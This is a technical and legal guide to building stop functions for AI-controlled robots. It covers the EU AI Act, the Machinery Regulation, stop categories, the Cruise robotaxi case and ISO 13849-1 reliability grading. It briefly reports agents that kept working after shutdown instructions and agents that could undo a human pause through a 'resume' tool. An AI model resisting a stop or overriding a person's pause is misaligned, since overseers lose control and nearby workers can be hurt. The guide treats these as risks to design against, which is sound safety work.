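*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the current wording of the AI Act. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output). Under Article 14(4)(e), they must also be able to intervene, or to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. All of these requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

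Article 14(4)(e) concerns halting the AI system, which may be only one part of the robot. On a narrow reading, an agent has halted once it stops writing tool calls, even if the robot's base is still rolling at 1.0 m/s. A builder shouldn't rely on that reading, because the aim of oversight under Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks to health and safety.

Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. A deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. It must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

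These articles will apply directly to the surgical robot's guidance AI and to a warehouse agent that ranks packers by speed. For AI that is high-risk because it is a safety component of machinery, the European Union plans to carry over only Article 14, not Article 26.

| Matter | Demanded only by the Machinery Regulation | Demanded only by Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The stop itself | Stop has priority over start; releasing the emergency stop does not restart the machine | A way to interrupt the AI system as such |
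| Failures | No hazard when power or network fails or returns; automatic stop when remote control loses its signal | Suspension of use when the deployer sees a risk |
| Protection without a person | The machine performs its own safety functions and works in a guarded zone or detects people | None |
| The person's powers | A remote supervisor may only stop, start or move the machine to safety | An overseer can disregard, override or reverse the AI's output |
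| The person's knowledge | A complete and accurate view of the machine's movement, with alerts | An understanding of the AI's limits and of automation bias |
| The employer | None | Competent, trained overseers with authority and support |

### Whether supervisors can do what the rules expect

Both laws depend on a person noticing trouble and acting. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents wears down the abilities it requires. When an agent repeatedly asks for approval, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which is known as approval fatigue. The agent also produces plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than anyone can review them. People who seldom have to step in lose track of the situation, and with long use they lose the skill to take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in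 1983 as an irony of automation, in which operators become less ready to handle a machine's failures as the machine does more of the work.

This position paper draws on earlier research and reports no experiment of its own, and much of its evidence on agents comes from programming and writing. Its account of experienced software developers, who tended to assume that an agent's plan accurately described what it would do, is still relevant to robots. A warehouse supervisor who assumed the same could approve "place tote on bench 3" without learning that a packer was leaning across the bench.

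*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) gives figures on how often people leave an available stop unused. Two language models from different laboratories independently classified reported incidents of AI harm, and Perez kept 1,213 of these for analysis. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of them, although a stop had been available in 340 of those 972 (35%). This is weak evidence about robots, because most of the incidents involve harms such as deepfakes and biased classification. The sample probably also misses many successful stops, since a stop that averts harm is less likely to be reported.

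Perez describes an accident that did not involve AI but is closer to conditions in a warehouse. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. None pressed the marked stop button, although anyone was allowed to, and the man died ten days later. Perez notes that such inaction is rare, citing research that found at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts. Even so, the case is a good reason to have packers practise pressing the robot's stop button, because a sign beside it may not be enough.

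Time is a harder limit for a remote supervisor. If a packer steps out two metres ahead of the warehouse robot, the robot covers that distance in two seconds. In that time the supervisor would have to notice, find the right video, understand it and click, and the command would have to cross the network. Only the scanner is fast enough. The supervisor is useful for trouble that builds up over half a minute or more, such as a robot that keeps stacking totes in front of an exit.

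Neither law sets a maximum number of robots per supervisor, but a simple calculation gives an upper limit for a particular site. The number of robots, times the alerts each one raises per hour, times the minutes it takes to resolve an alert, gives the minutes per hour that the supervisor is busy. For example, if each robot raises three alerts an hour and each alert takes two minutes, ten robots fill the whole hour and alerts will queue. Five robots fill half the hour, but two alerts can still arrive together. These rates are invented, so a builder should measure the real ones in a trial that includes the end of a long shift, when attention is likely to be at its worst, and then set the limit well below the number of robots that would fill the hour.

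The Machinery Regulation makes some allowance for human limits. Under section 1.1.6, manufacturers must avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, and the supervisory function relies on alerts instead of constant watching. The AI Act mainly relies on overseers being aware of automation bias, but awareness doesn't cure it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest more practical measures. Developers can build in deliberate pauses and design screens that help a person regain an understanding of the situation. Employers can rotate staff, train them to recognise fatigue and keep their practical skills in use. For the warehouse robot, the most valuable measure is probably to have it stop before it raises the alert, so that a slow response loses a few minutes' work but doesn't injure anyone.

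### Who may order a halt, and on what evidence

Perez mainly criticises the law. Article 14(4)(e) mentions a stop button and a safe state, but does not specify who may stop the system, what evidence justifies stopping it, what counts as a safe state or who is accountable if nobody acts in time. No public authority has power over the button. The deployer decides whether to suspend use, based on the provider's instructions. An authority can have a non-compliant system withdrawn or disabled, but that follows an evaluation and can take up to fifteen working days. The law also gives no weight to what a bystander has seen.

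Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that Article 14 can work for agents. They argue that it assumes an overseer can follow an agent's behaviour in real time, and that halting or reversing the agent's actions is technically feasible. An automatic kill switch also needs someone to specify its triggers in advance, which is often impossible when an agent faces a new situation. They add that deployers have no clear duty to carry out the oversight measures that the provider designs. That last point seems overstated, because Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, which must describe those measures. It also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources "for the purpose of implementing" the measures, which seems to assume that they will implement them.

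Robots are subject to the Machinery Regulation as well as the AI Act. Perez surveyed forty instruments whose core task is to govern AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. The forty do not include the Machinery Regulation, which answers several of Perez's questions for robots. A packer who can reach the emergency stop button may press it without permission or any knowledge of the model. The only standard of evidence in Section 1.2.4 is actual or impending danger. Releasing the button does not restart the machine.

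Triggers also become easier to define. Nobody can list everything an agent might do, but "a person is inside the zone" is a usable trigger whatever the agent is trying to do.

Perez's own data also support this. In 64 of the incidents involving physical harm, nobody stopped the system and no stop was available, although one would have been possible. The missing element was technical in 51 and legal in 13. For economic, societal and informational harms, it was mostly legal. The support is modest because only 9 of the 51 technical gaps involved robots, while 18 involved chatbots and other conversational systems. Perez also describes this breakdown as exploratory.

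The reply answers only part of the criticism. A red button suits a machine that is safer when it stands still, but a surgical robot may injure the patient by stopping mid-cut, so it matters a great deal who decides to stop it and what they need to know first. Each button also halts only one robot, even if a single cloud agent is sending dangerous commands to four hundred robots at thirty sites. Perez points out that different firms often control the model, the agent's program and the servers, and that stopping one of these can leave the others running. No law that Perez examined provides for a halt at several such points at once.

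The rules also do not guarantee every supervisor the authority to intervene. Only Article 26 obliges an employer to give overseers that authority, and it does not cover an ordinary warehouse planning system outside the high-risk class. A supervisor of such a system may have a working stop control but face complaints from a manager each time using it delays orders.

Technical standards may close some of these gaps. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that a draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, covers human oversight under Article 14, and that the standards bodies aimed to finish it in the last quarter of 2026. A standard can describe how a stop procedure should work and what the overseer's screen should show, but it can't give a public authority a power that the Act withholds. It may also leave details open, since Gardhouse and colleagues report that the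 standard on accuracy sets out methods and metrics but no thresholds.

A warehouse can set its own written rules for stopping robots without waiting for the standard. These rules can let anyone on site stop any robot on suspicion alone, let the supervisor halt the whole fleet, protect them all from blame for a mistaken stop, and name the person who checks the cause before a restart. The rules also have to specify what condition each robot should be in when it stops, because both laws use the term "safe state" without defining it.

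## Choosing the safe state and the kind of stop

Cutting the power can make a robot drop its load, so the right way to stop it depends on what it is doing at that moment. If the warehouse robot stops its wheels but drops a tote, the falling tote could do more harm than the collision the stop prevents. A 10 kg tote that falls one metre onto a kneeling packer lands with about 98 joules of energy, while the whole robot, at 150 kg and 1.0 m/s, carries 75 joules.

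Much of the engineering guidance is based on simpler machines. *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen and colleagues, 2019), a guide from the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, describes cutting power to the motors as the simplest way to prevent movement while someone reaches into a danger zone. Its example circuits all assume that the machine is safe without power. The guide deals separately with loads that gravity can pull down. A robot arm usually has such a load, even if it is only the arm's own weight.

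### Stop categories and drive functions

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories according to what happens to the motor's power. IEC 61800-5-2, which covers safety in variable-speed drives, defines the drive functions that carry out these stops. The pairing of categories and functions in this table comes from Pilz's *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2*, and the category descriptions follow Lenze's *Stop categories*. Both companies make automation equipment.

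| Stop category | Drive function | What the drive does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe torque off (STO) | Removes the energy that produces torque at once, so the motor coasts unless a brake stops it |
| 1 | Safe stop 1 (SS1) | Slows the motor, then applies STO |
| 2 | Safe stop 2 (SS2) | Slows the motor, then keeps it powered in safe operating stop (SOS), which monitors the standstill |

The category numbers do not rank the stops by safety or reliability. ISO 13849-1 grades the reliability of the stop circuit separately, using performance levels.

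Safe torque off (STO) removes a motor's torque but doesn't brake it. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* describes its purpose as helping to prevent an unintended start-up, not stopping a motor. Load and friction then determine how soon the machine comes to rest, as Nidec's *Drives and machine safety* (2018) points out. STO alone would leave the warehouse robot's base rolling, so the builder needs brakes that engage when the current is cut. Many such brakes are holding brakes, which are sized to keep a stationary axle still and wear quickly if they have to stop a moving one every few minutes.

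SS1 avoids that wear by using the motor to slow the wheels before the power goes off. Some drives monitor the speed and apply STO as soon as it strays from the planned ramp. Others simply apply STO after a set time. With a timer alone, if the delay is 0.5 seconds and a fault stops the drive from slowing the motor, the robot can travel half a metre at full speed before the power goes off.

SS2 suits an arm that has to hold a tote in the air briefly. It ends in SOS, which MB Drive Services' *VFD safety functions* describes as preventing unwanted motion of a drive held in position. (The same page wrongly lists STO as category 2.) SOS is the usual way to provide the operational stop that the Machinery Regulation allows. If the joint moves too far, the drive typically falls back to STO, so the arm still needs a brake strong enough to hold the load.

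These functions act on motors. A suction gripper works by air pressure, so the builder has to decide separately what it does in each kind of stop.

### Who starts a stop, and who resets it

ISO 13850 is the standard for emergency stops. Its 2006 edition specifies that "a single human action" starts the stop (ISO, 2006). According to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the 2015 edition, the stop must also override other functions, and people must be able to tell which machines each button stops. In a warehouse with eight identical robots and a conveyor, that calls for a clear marking beside each button.

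An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on the risk assessment. Lenze states that category 2 must not be used for switching off in an emergency. According to iTeh Standards' summary of the 2006 edition, the stop also must not impair devices for releasing trapped people.

| | Emergency stop | Protective stop | Software stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what starts it | A person, at a dedicated device | A safety function, such as the scanner's | The supervisor's screen, the agent or the robot software |
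| What it cuts | Power to the dangerous movement, at once or after slowing | The dangerous movement; the motors may stay powered in a monitored standstill | New commands or the target speed; the motors usually stay powered, with no rated monitoring |
| How it resets | A deliberate manual reset, then a separate start command | Automatically, if that creates no hazard; otherwise by hand | By another software command, possibly from the agent |

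Protective stops are often bearable in daily use only if the robot can restart automatically, because a robot that needed a manual reset each time someone crossed the aisle would get little done. Section 1.2.3 of the Machinery Regulation's Annex III allows a machine in automatic mode to restart without intervention if this does not lead to a hazardous situation. The builder therefore has to check whether a clear scanner zone means that nobody is in danger. That may be true when the robot is driving with its arm folded, but not when a packer is leaning over the bench, out of the scanner's view and within reach of the arm.

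If the stop is in software, an agent with a "resume" tool can undo the supervisor's pause, perhaps because it has instructions to recover from interruptions. The robot software should reject "resume" commands from the agent after a person has paused the robot.

### A stop followed by a harmful manoeuvre

A vehicle that has stopped correctly can still hurt someone by moving again. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, stopped with a pedestrian underneath it and then dragged her along the road. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the distances and speeds in a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with California's Public Utilities Commission.

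At about 9:29 pm, the unoccupied taxi and a human-driven Nissan pulled away side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the taxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's, where the Nissan hit her at about 21.7 mph (35 km/h) without braking. The impact threw her into the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the taxi reached her. The taxi sent its brake command about half a second later. It struck her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and its left front wheel ran over her.

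The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, then moved off again less than a tenth of a second later. It dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) and stopped for good 8.8 seconds after the impact. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) reports that she survived with severe injuries.

The second movement was part of the design. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision the software either pulled the car out of traffic or kept it stationary, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Just before the impact, the laser sensors used for collision detection had only the woman's raised leg in view. The software located her beside the car, classified the collision as a side impact and selected a pull-over instead of an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost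 lane, but a mislabelled lane edge in its map led the software to reject that position as a place to stop. Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never classified or tracked them after the impact. The drag ended only because her body held the car back. This made one rear wheel rotate out of step with the others, and a check for impaired movement stopped the car. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m). Cruise's remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then.

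The pull-over was meant to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman objects that the name implies more safety than the definition requires. After a collision, a vehicle's operator should know where every nearby person is, including anyone underneath, before the vehicle moves. Koopman accepts that clearing the lane quickly is desirable, and suspects that public criticism of stranded robotaxis had pushed Cruise towards doing so. But he thinks a brief wait for remote staff is worth the blocked traffic. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating, which supports waiting.

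Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and reported that the updated version would have kept the taxi stationary. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, which is too rare for ordinary test driving to reveal. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 and accused the company of failing to disclose the drag. Cruise had ceased business operations by the time the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, closed its investigation in January 2025 (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

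After any contact or unexplained jolt, the warehouse robot should likewise stay where it is, even if it blocks the aisle, until a person has looked around and underneath it.

### From hazards to a stop

A builder can work out the stops before writing any code:

1. Split the task into phases. A new phase begins whenever the load, the robot's posture or its contact with people changes.
2. List the hazards in each phase, including those that stopping would create, such as a falling load, a trapped hand, a robot that tips over or a blocked exit.
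3. Describe an acceptable end state in terms that someone can measure: wheel speed, arm position, grip and location.
4. Choose the stop that reaches this state for each moving part, and check what happens if the power fails on the way.
5. Decide who may restart the robot, from where, and what that person must see first.

Step 4 checks the power because category 1 and 2 stops need electricity to slow the motors. If the battery connection breaks, every stop becomes a category 0 stop. Brakes and grippers must therefore leave the robot in a tolerable condition if power fails in any phase, even where the builder has planned a gentler stop.

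If a robot uses different stops in different phases, its safety controller must also identify the current phase. If the controller relies on the agent for this, a mistake by the agent can lead it to select the wrong stop. A safety-rated switch can detect whether the arm is folded, independently of the agent. Where no sensor can distinguish two phases, the builder should choose one stop that is acceptable in both.

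The table applies the procedure to one delivery by the warehouse robot.

| Phase | Main hazards | Acceptable end state | Stop | Who may restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving empty | The base hits or runs over someone | Wheels still, brakes on, arm folded | SS1 on the wheels | Automatic after a scanner stop; a person after contact or an emergency stop |
| Carrying a load overhead | The tote falls, the arm sags, the robot tips | Base and arm still, tote secure, nobody below | Gentle SS1 on the wheels; SS2 on the arm, or SS1 with brakes in an emergency | A person on site who can see under the load |
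| Gripping an object a person is touching | The arm pulls or crushes a hand; the person suddenly takes the full weight | Arm still, grip unchanged, hands free to leave | SS2 on the arm; SS1 with brakes in an emergency | A person at the bench, once all hands are clear |

Braking hard with a tote held high could tip the robot, but braking gently takes more distance. The safety controller can resolve this by limiting the speed whenever the arm is up. Forbidding the robot to drive with a raised load is better still, because it can lower the tote before it sets off.

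In an emergency stop, the arm's brakes should grip before the drive removes torque. Otherwise the load is briefly unsupported, and an unsupported object falls about 5 cm in a tenth of a second. The suction needs a valve that keeps the vacuum when the pump stops, but vacuum leaks, so this stopped state is safe only for a limited time. The robot should sound an alarm to keep people away until someone has supported the tote or supervised its descent.

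The handover at the bench is the hardest phase because opening the gripper would give the packer the tote's whole weight without warning, while tightening it or moving the arm could crush fingers against the bench. Holding still is usually the least bad response. Werner and colleagues list safely-limited torque as a drive function, which the builder can use during the handover to limit how hard the arm can push before any stop begins.

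If a hand is already trapped, holding still fails because the brakes keep it there. The packer needs a manual release that works without power and is within reach of the other arm. An automatic retreat is risky unless the builder can show that backing away frees the hand from every likely position. The remote supervisor should not be able to restart the robot in this phase, since a camera may not show a finger behind the tote.

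The single red button has to work in all these phases, so on this robot it should slow the wheels and joints, close the brakes, cut the motor power and keep the gripper's hold.

### When the agent's authorisation ends in mid-task

An agent acts under a permission, such as a supervisor's approval of a plan or a login that expires. That permission may end while the robot is moving, for example if a customer cancels an order when the tote is halfway off the shelf.

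Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, distinguishes this case from a fault or a hazard. Carrying the cancelled tote to a bench may be safe, but it is no longer authorised. Unlike a bank transfer, a physical action is not atomic, meaning that it can be left partly done. Stopping midway can create a risk that finishing the action would have avoided. Gill-Lakhowal therefore recommends approved exit states.

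For the warehouse robot, the software should refuse all new calls from the agent as soon as the permission ends. The robot's own computer then runs a short exit routine that a person has approved for the current phase, with no further decisions by the agent. If the robot is driving empty, it stops in the nearest marked bay. If it is holding a tote overhead and sensors confirm that the space below is clear, it lowers the tote onto a free surface. Otherwise, it holds the tote still and calls for help. During a handover, it stays still until the packer has let go or taken the tote. The scanner and the emergency stop keep priority throughout. After a collision, no exit routine should run, because Cruise's pull-over was such a routine.

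The supervisor's screen should have separate controls for "end task" and "stop", because a stop command must not send the robot to a parking bay. Since a message withdrawing permission might never arrive, the builder can make each permission expire after a short time and have the robot treat a missing renewal as a withdrawal.

Some exits may already exist. Gill-Lakhowal points to two standards, PackML for machine states and ISA-88 for batch processes, and to fail positions, the positions that valves and similar parts take when they lose power. Builders should check how much of the task these cover. The suggested test is to withdraw authorisation at random moments and compare the robot's behaviour with the approved plan.

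Randomly timed withdrawals can miss short phases. If a handover takes 2 seconds of a 60-second task, a tester needs about 89 random withdrawals for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. The tester should add withdrawals aimed at the handover and at the transitions between phases.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

A category 0 stop makes a balancing humanoid fall. The top of a stiff 1.7 m pole that topples about its base hits the floor at about 7 m/s. A humanoid with locked joints would fall much like the pole, while one with limp joints would crumple and probably land more slowly. Joint brakes, which keep a raised arm from dropping, could therefore make a standing humanoid's fall more dangerous.

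An emergency stop also cannot end with the robot standing still under power, because category 2 stops are not allowed for this purpose. In principle, the robot could perform a category 1 stop by freezing its arms, lowering itself into a crouch or onto a support, and then cutting the power. This may take a few seconds, during which the motors can still injure someone. It also depends on the balance software, which may be the part that has failed. If a person's hand is caught in the robot's elbow, cutting the power immediately may be better for that person but worse for a colleague standing beside the robot.

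A builder can reduce the conflict by keeping people at least a body length away, hanging the robot from an overhead frame during tests, or choosing a wheeled base that is stable without power. A battery reserve can power the crouch if the main supply fails. An immediate power cut should remain available in case the crouch does not finish in time, but it is acceptable only if the area where the robot could fall is empty.

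Manufacturers are shipping these robots before they have their own standard. Rachman and colleagues report that manufacturers shipped about 2,500 humanoids in 2024 and were projected to ship around 82,000 in 2026. They also note that a strong wind can still knock over a state-of-the-art model. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes balancing robots; ISO 10218, for industrial robots, does not address the risks of moving around; and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites.

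ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill that gap. It covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need active control to balance and could become unstable without power. These include two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. The standard doesn't cover robots in homes or robots whose travel is entirely under human control. A planned second part will cover integrating the robots into particular applications.

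The standard remains unpublished. ISO had a working draft in June 2025 and a year later was consulting its committee on the next version. *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (2026) confirmed in August that no type C standard (one for a particular kind of machine) had appeared for these robots. National standards bodies still have to comment and vote on a later draft, so publication before the second half of 2027 seems unlikely.

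DIN, the German standards body, opened a project in March 2026 to adopt the text as a European standard too. Even after adoption, the standard would give a presumption of conformity only once the Official Journal cited it. Anyone who sells a humanoid for factory work in the EU after 20 January 2027 will therefore have to use a risk assessment to justify its safe state, including where the robot lands if the power fails.

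## Building a stop that does not depend on the AI agent

After choosing the right stop for each phase, a builder still has to make sure the signal reaches the motors even when the agent, the network or the robot's own computer has failed. The button or scanner therefore needs a separate route to the brakes, and the builder needs a way to judge how reliable that route is.

### Two routes to the same wheels

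On the warehouse robot, the safety controller sends a small current through each of two separate pairs of contacts in the red button. Pressing the button forces both pairs open, and the controller stops the robot if either current is lost. A cut wire or a loose plug also interrupts the current, so these faults halt the robot instead of disabling the button. A short circuit between the two wires could hide a contact that no longer opens. Many safety controllers therefore send brief test pulses down each wire at different times and stop the robot if a pulse appears on the wrong one.

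The scanner also has two outputs, which stay on while its zone is clear and switch off when something enters the zone or the scanner detects an internal fault.

After either signal, the safety controller commands the drives to slow the wheels and starts a timer. When the timer expires, the controller switches off the two inputs on each drive that permit torque. It also cuts the current that holds the brakes open, so springs close them. The controller notifies the robot software, which can't delay or cancel the stop.

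Commercial robot arms already work this way. The *Safety FAQ* from the Danish manufacturer Universal Robots, updated in May 2026, lists eight safety inputs and eight safety outputs, each with two channels. The red button brings the arm to a controlled stop and then removes the power, while a scanner or light curtain normally triggers a stop that leaves the arm powered and monitored. One output can signal that the robot is not stopping, and a builder could use that signal to cut the power supply further upstream.

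Suppose the supervisor's only way to stop the robot is to send a message to the agent. The message crosses the internet to the cloud server and waits until the model has finished its current reply. The model then has to write a "stop" call, which travels back to the robot's computer and down to the drives. If any of these steps fails, the robot may not stop.

| What goes wrong | Stop sent through the agent | Stop from the button or scanner |
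|---|---|---|
| A process hangs | The server never writes the call, or the robot's computer never acts on it and the drives keep their last target speed | The safety controller removes the torque anyway |
| The network drops | The click or the call never arrives | All the wiring is on the robot |
| The command queues | The stop waits behind a slow reply or an unfinished "goto" | The loss of current takes effect without queueing |
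| The agent decides wrongly | The model misreads the message, calls the wrong tool or judges that finishing the job is better | The route contains no model |

In tests, AI agents have sometimes continued a task after software told them to shut down. Sending a pause command straight to the motion controller means the agent doesn't decide whether to obey it, and avoids most of the queueing delay, but the command still depends on the network and the robot's computer.

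A builder can make the safety route depend on the main computer without noticing, for instance by passing a safety output through it to save a cable. Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019) warn in *Functional safety of machine controls*, a guide from the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, that duplicating the software on a single piece of hardware generally gives no protection if the hardware fails. A simple check is to freeze the robot's computer while the robot is driving in an empty area, and then press the stop button. The tester should repeat this with the network cut and with the agent still sending "goto" calls.

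### How ISO 13849-1 grades a safety function

A stop circuit that is separate from the AI agent can still be unreliable. ISO 13849-1 grades reliability in performance levels from a to e, where e is the most reliable. Hauke and colleagues describe the 2015 edition of the standard, and the 2023 edition keeps the same basic scheme.

The builder first works out which level the hazard requires, based on how badly the robot could hurt someone, how often people are exposed and whether they could realistically get out of the way. A 150 kg robot can break a packer's leg and packers are in the aisles all day, so the required level is d if they can usually step aside and e if they cannot. *Safety of machinery*, a 2022 guide from the German electrical industry association ZVEI, summarises a draft of the 2023 edition. In that draft, people have a limited chance of escaping a machine part that moves at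 up to 1.0 m/s, and no chance if it moves faster. The warehouse robot travels at 1.0 m/s, so raising its speed to 1.2 m/s for faster deliveries could mean that the scanner stop needs level e.

The next task is to show that the design reaches the required level. Each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour (PFHD). A failure is dangerous if it prevents the safety function from working, so a brake that jams open counts, but one that jams shut is only a nuisance.

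| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Matching level in IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | None |
| b | 3×10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | None |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3×10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 |
| e | Below 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 |

The circuit's rating depends on its category, the reliability of its parts, the quality of its self-tests and its resistance to failures that affect both channels at once.

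**Categories** describe the circuit's structure and what a fault does to it. They are separate from stop categories 0 to 2, which concern the motor's power.

| Category | Structure | Effect of one fault | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | One channel, ordinary parts | The function can fail | b |
| 1 | One channel, well-tried parts | The function can fail, but less often | c |
| 2 | One channel with automatic tests | The function can fail between tests | d |
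| 3 | Usually two channels | The function still works, but undetected faults can build up | e, though d is more common |
| 4 | Two channels with thorough tests | The function still works, even if undetected faults build up | e |

**Mean time to dangerous failure**, or MTTFD, measures the reliability of the parts in years. It is an average over many parts of the same type, so any one part may fail sooner. Under the standard, 3 to 10 years is low, 10 to 30 is medium and 30 to 100 is high. A designer may not claim more than 100 years for a channel, except in Category 4.

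This cap is why a single untested channel cannot be rated above level c. The failure rate is the inverse of the MTTFD, so at 8,760 hours per year, an MTTFD of 100 years gives 1 ÷ (100 × 8,760), or about 1.1×10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, which is in the band for level c. Category B limits the MTTFD to 30 years, which gives 3.8×10⁻⁶ per hour and level b.

**Diagnostic coverage** is the share of dangerous failures that the circuit's own tests detect. Under the standard, coverage below 60% counts as none, from 60% as low, from 90% as medium and from 99% as high. Detecting a fault is only useful if the circuit then brings the machine to a safe state in time. Hauke and colleagues say that the part that evaluates the tests normally has to be outside the channel under test, for example in a separate watchdog (a timer that reacts when a device stops responding). If a processor checks only itself,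 one crash can disable both the function and the check.

In Category 2, tests should also run about 100 times as often as the function is needed. If people trip the warehouse robot's scanner 20 times an hour, that means 2,000 tests an hour, or one every 1.8 seconds. Electronics can manage this, but a mechanical brake can't. The alternative is to test each time the function is needed, provided the test detects the fault and stops the machine before anyone reaches the hazard.

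The red button has the opposite problem, because it may go unpressed for a year. Hauke and colleagues report that relays and similar switching parts need a test at least once every twelve months for level d in Category 3, and once a month for level e. The warehouse should therefore add pressing the button to its maintenance schedule.

**Common cause failures** disable both channels together. A voltage surge might damage them both, or water might get into the connector they share. The standard lists eight countermeasures worth 100 points in total and requires at least 65. For example, physically separating the channels earns 15 points, and building them on different principles earns 20. The standard's calculations assume that, at 65 points, common causes account for 2% of a channel's dangerous failures. If each channel runs for an average of 30 years before a dangerous failure, 2% comes to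 7.6×10⁻⁸ failures per hour. At 10% it would be 3.8×10⁻⁷, and Hauke and colleagues say that from 10% upward, having two channels brings almost no benefit.

### Adding up the warehouse robot's stop

A scanner stop works only if the scanner, the safety controller and the drives with their brakes all work, so the builder adds their failure rates. Suppose the data sheets and calculations give these values:

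- safety scanner: 5×10⁻⁸ per hour
- safety controller: 1.2×10⁻⁷ per hour
- drives and brakes: 3×10⁻⁸ per hour

The total is 2.0×10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or one every 5 million hours, which is within the band for level d. A fleet of 100 robots that each work 4,000 hours a year would have one dangerous failure about every 12.5 years. That failure would injure someone only if a person were in the robot's way before anybody noticed it.

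According to ZVEI, reaching a performance level requires the right category, diagnostic coverage and measures against common-cause failures, as well as the right PFHD value. Every subsystem has to reach level d separately. If the brakes depend on one relay without diagnostic tests, that part of the circuit cannot exceed level c, even if the total PFHD value is good enough for level d.

The calculation does not account for design mistakes. If someone sets the scanner's zone 30 cm too short, the robot stops too late every time, even if every component works perfectly. The same applies to faulty safety software or two crossed wires. The standard therefore also has requirements for specification, software and validation, which is the final check that the function suits the application. The calculation assumes a working life of 20 years, so parts that wear out sooner need replacing on time.

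IEC 62061 serves the same purpose but uses a different scale, the safety integrity level (SIL). Both standards cover electrical, hydraulic, pneumatic and mechanical parts, and a builder can use a SIL 2 subsystem in a level d function. Their rules on structure differ. Those in IEC 62061 depend on how many faults a subsystem tolerates and on its safe failure fraction, the share of all failures that are either harmless or detected. A single-channel subsystem can reach SIL 2 if that share is at least 90%. Developers of complex programmable devices, such as the safety controller itself, must use the more detailed IEC 61508.

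### What the 2025 robot standards require

ISO 10218, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), applies these grades to industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, for manufacturers, and Part 2 covers the finished installation, for companies that integrate robots into workplaces. For the warehouse robot, the standard is useful mainly for the arm.

Part 1 has separate clauses for emergency stops, protective stops and normal stops. The normal stop is new as a safety function. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* (2026), it is for occasions such as the end of a shift, must not release the load by accident, and should discourage people from using the emergency stop as an off switch. A table from ÚNMS SR (2025), the Slovak standards office, matches the clauses to the legal requirements and assigns the law's "operational stop", in which the motors stay powered,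 to the clause on protective stops.

Part 2 gives each safety function a default level:

| Function | What it must do | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | End all hazardous machine functions | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | End the hazardous functions that the protective device controls | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | Keep the speed at or below the set limit, at most 250 mm/s | PL d or SIL 2 |

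All three are mandatory. The red emergency stop button has a lower default level than the scanner's protective stop, probably because the emergency stop is a backup that people rarely need, while the protective stop is the main safeguard and may act hundreds of times a day. Manufacturers can exceed the default, and Universal Robots certifies both stops at level d.

A designer may depart from the defaults after a more comprehensive risk assessment. IBF Solutions describes the annex containing the defaults as informative, while the switch manufacturer IDEC lists it as normative, meaning binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard. A builder who wants a lower level than the default should first check the annex's status in the standard itself.

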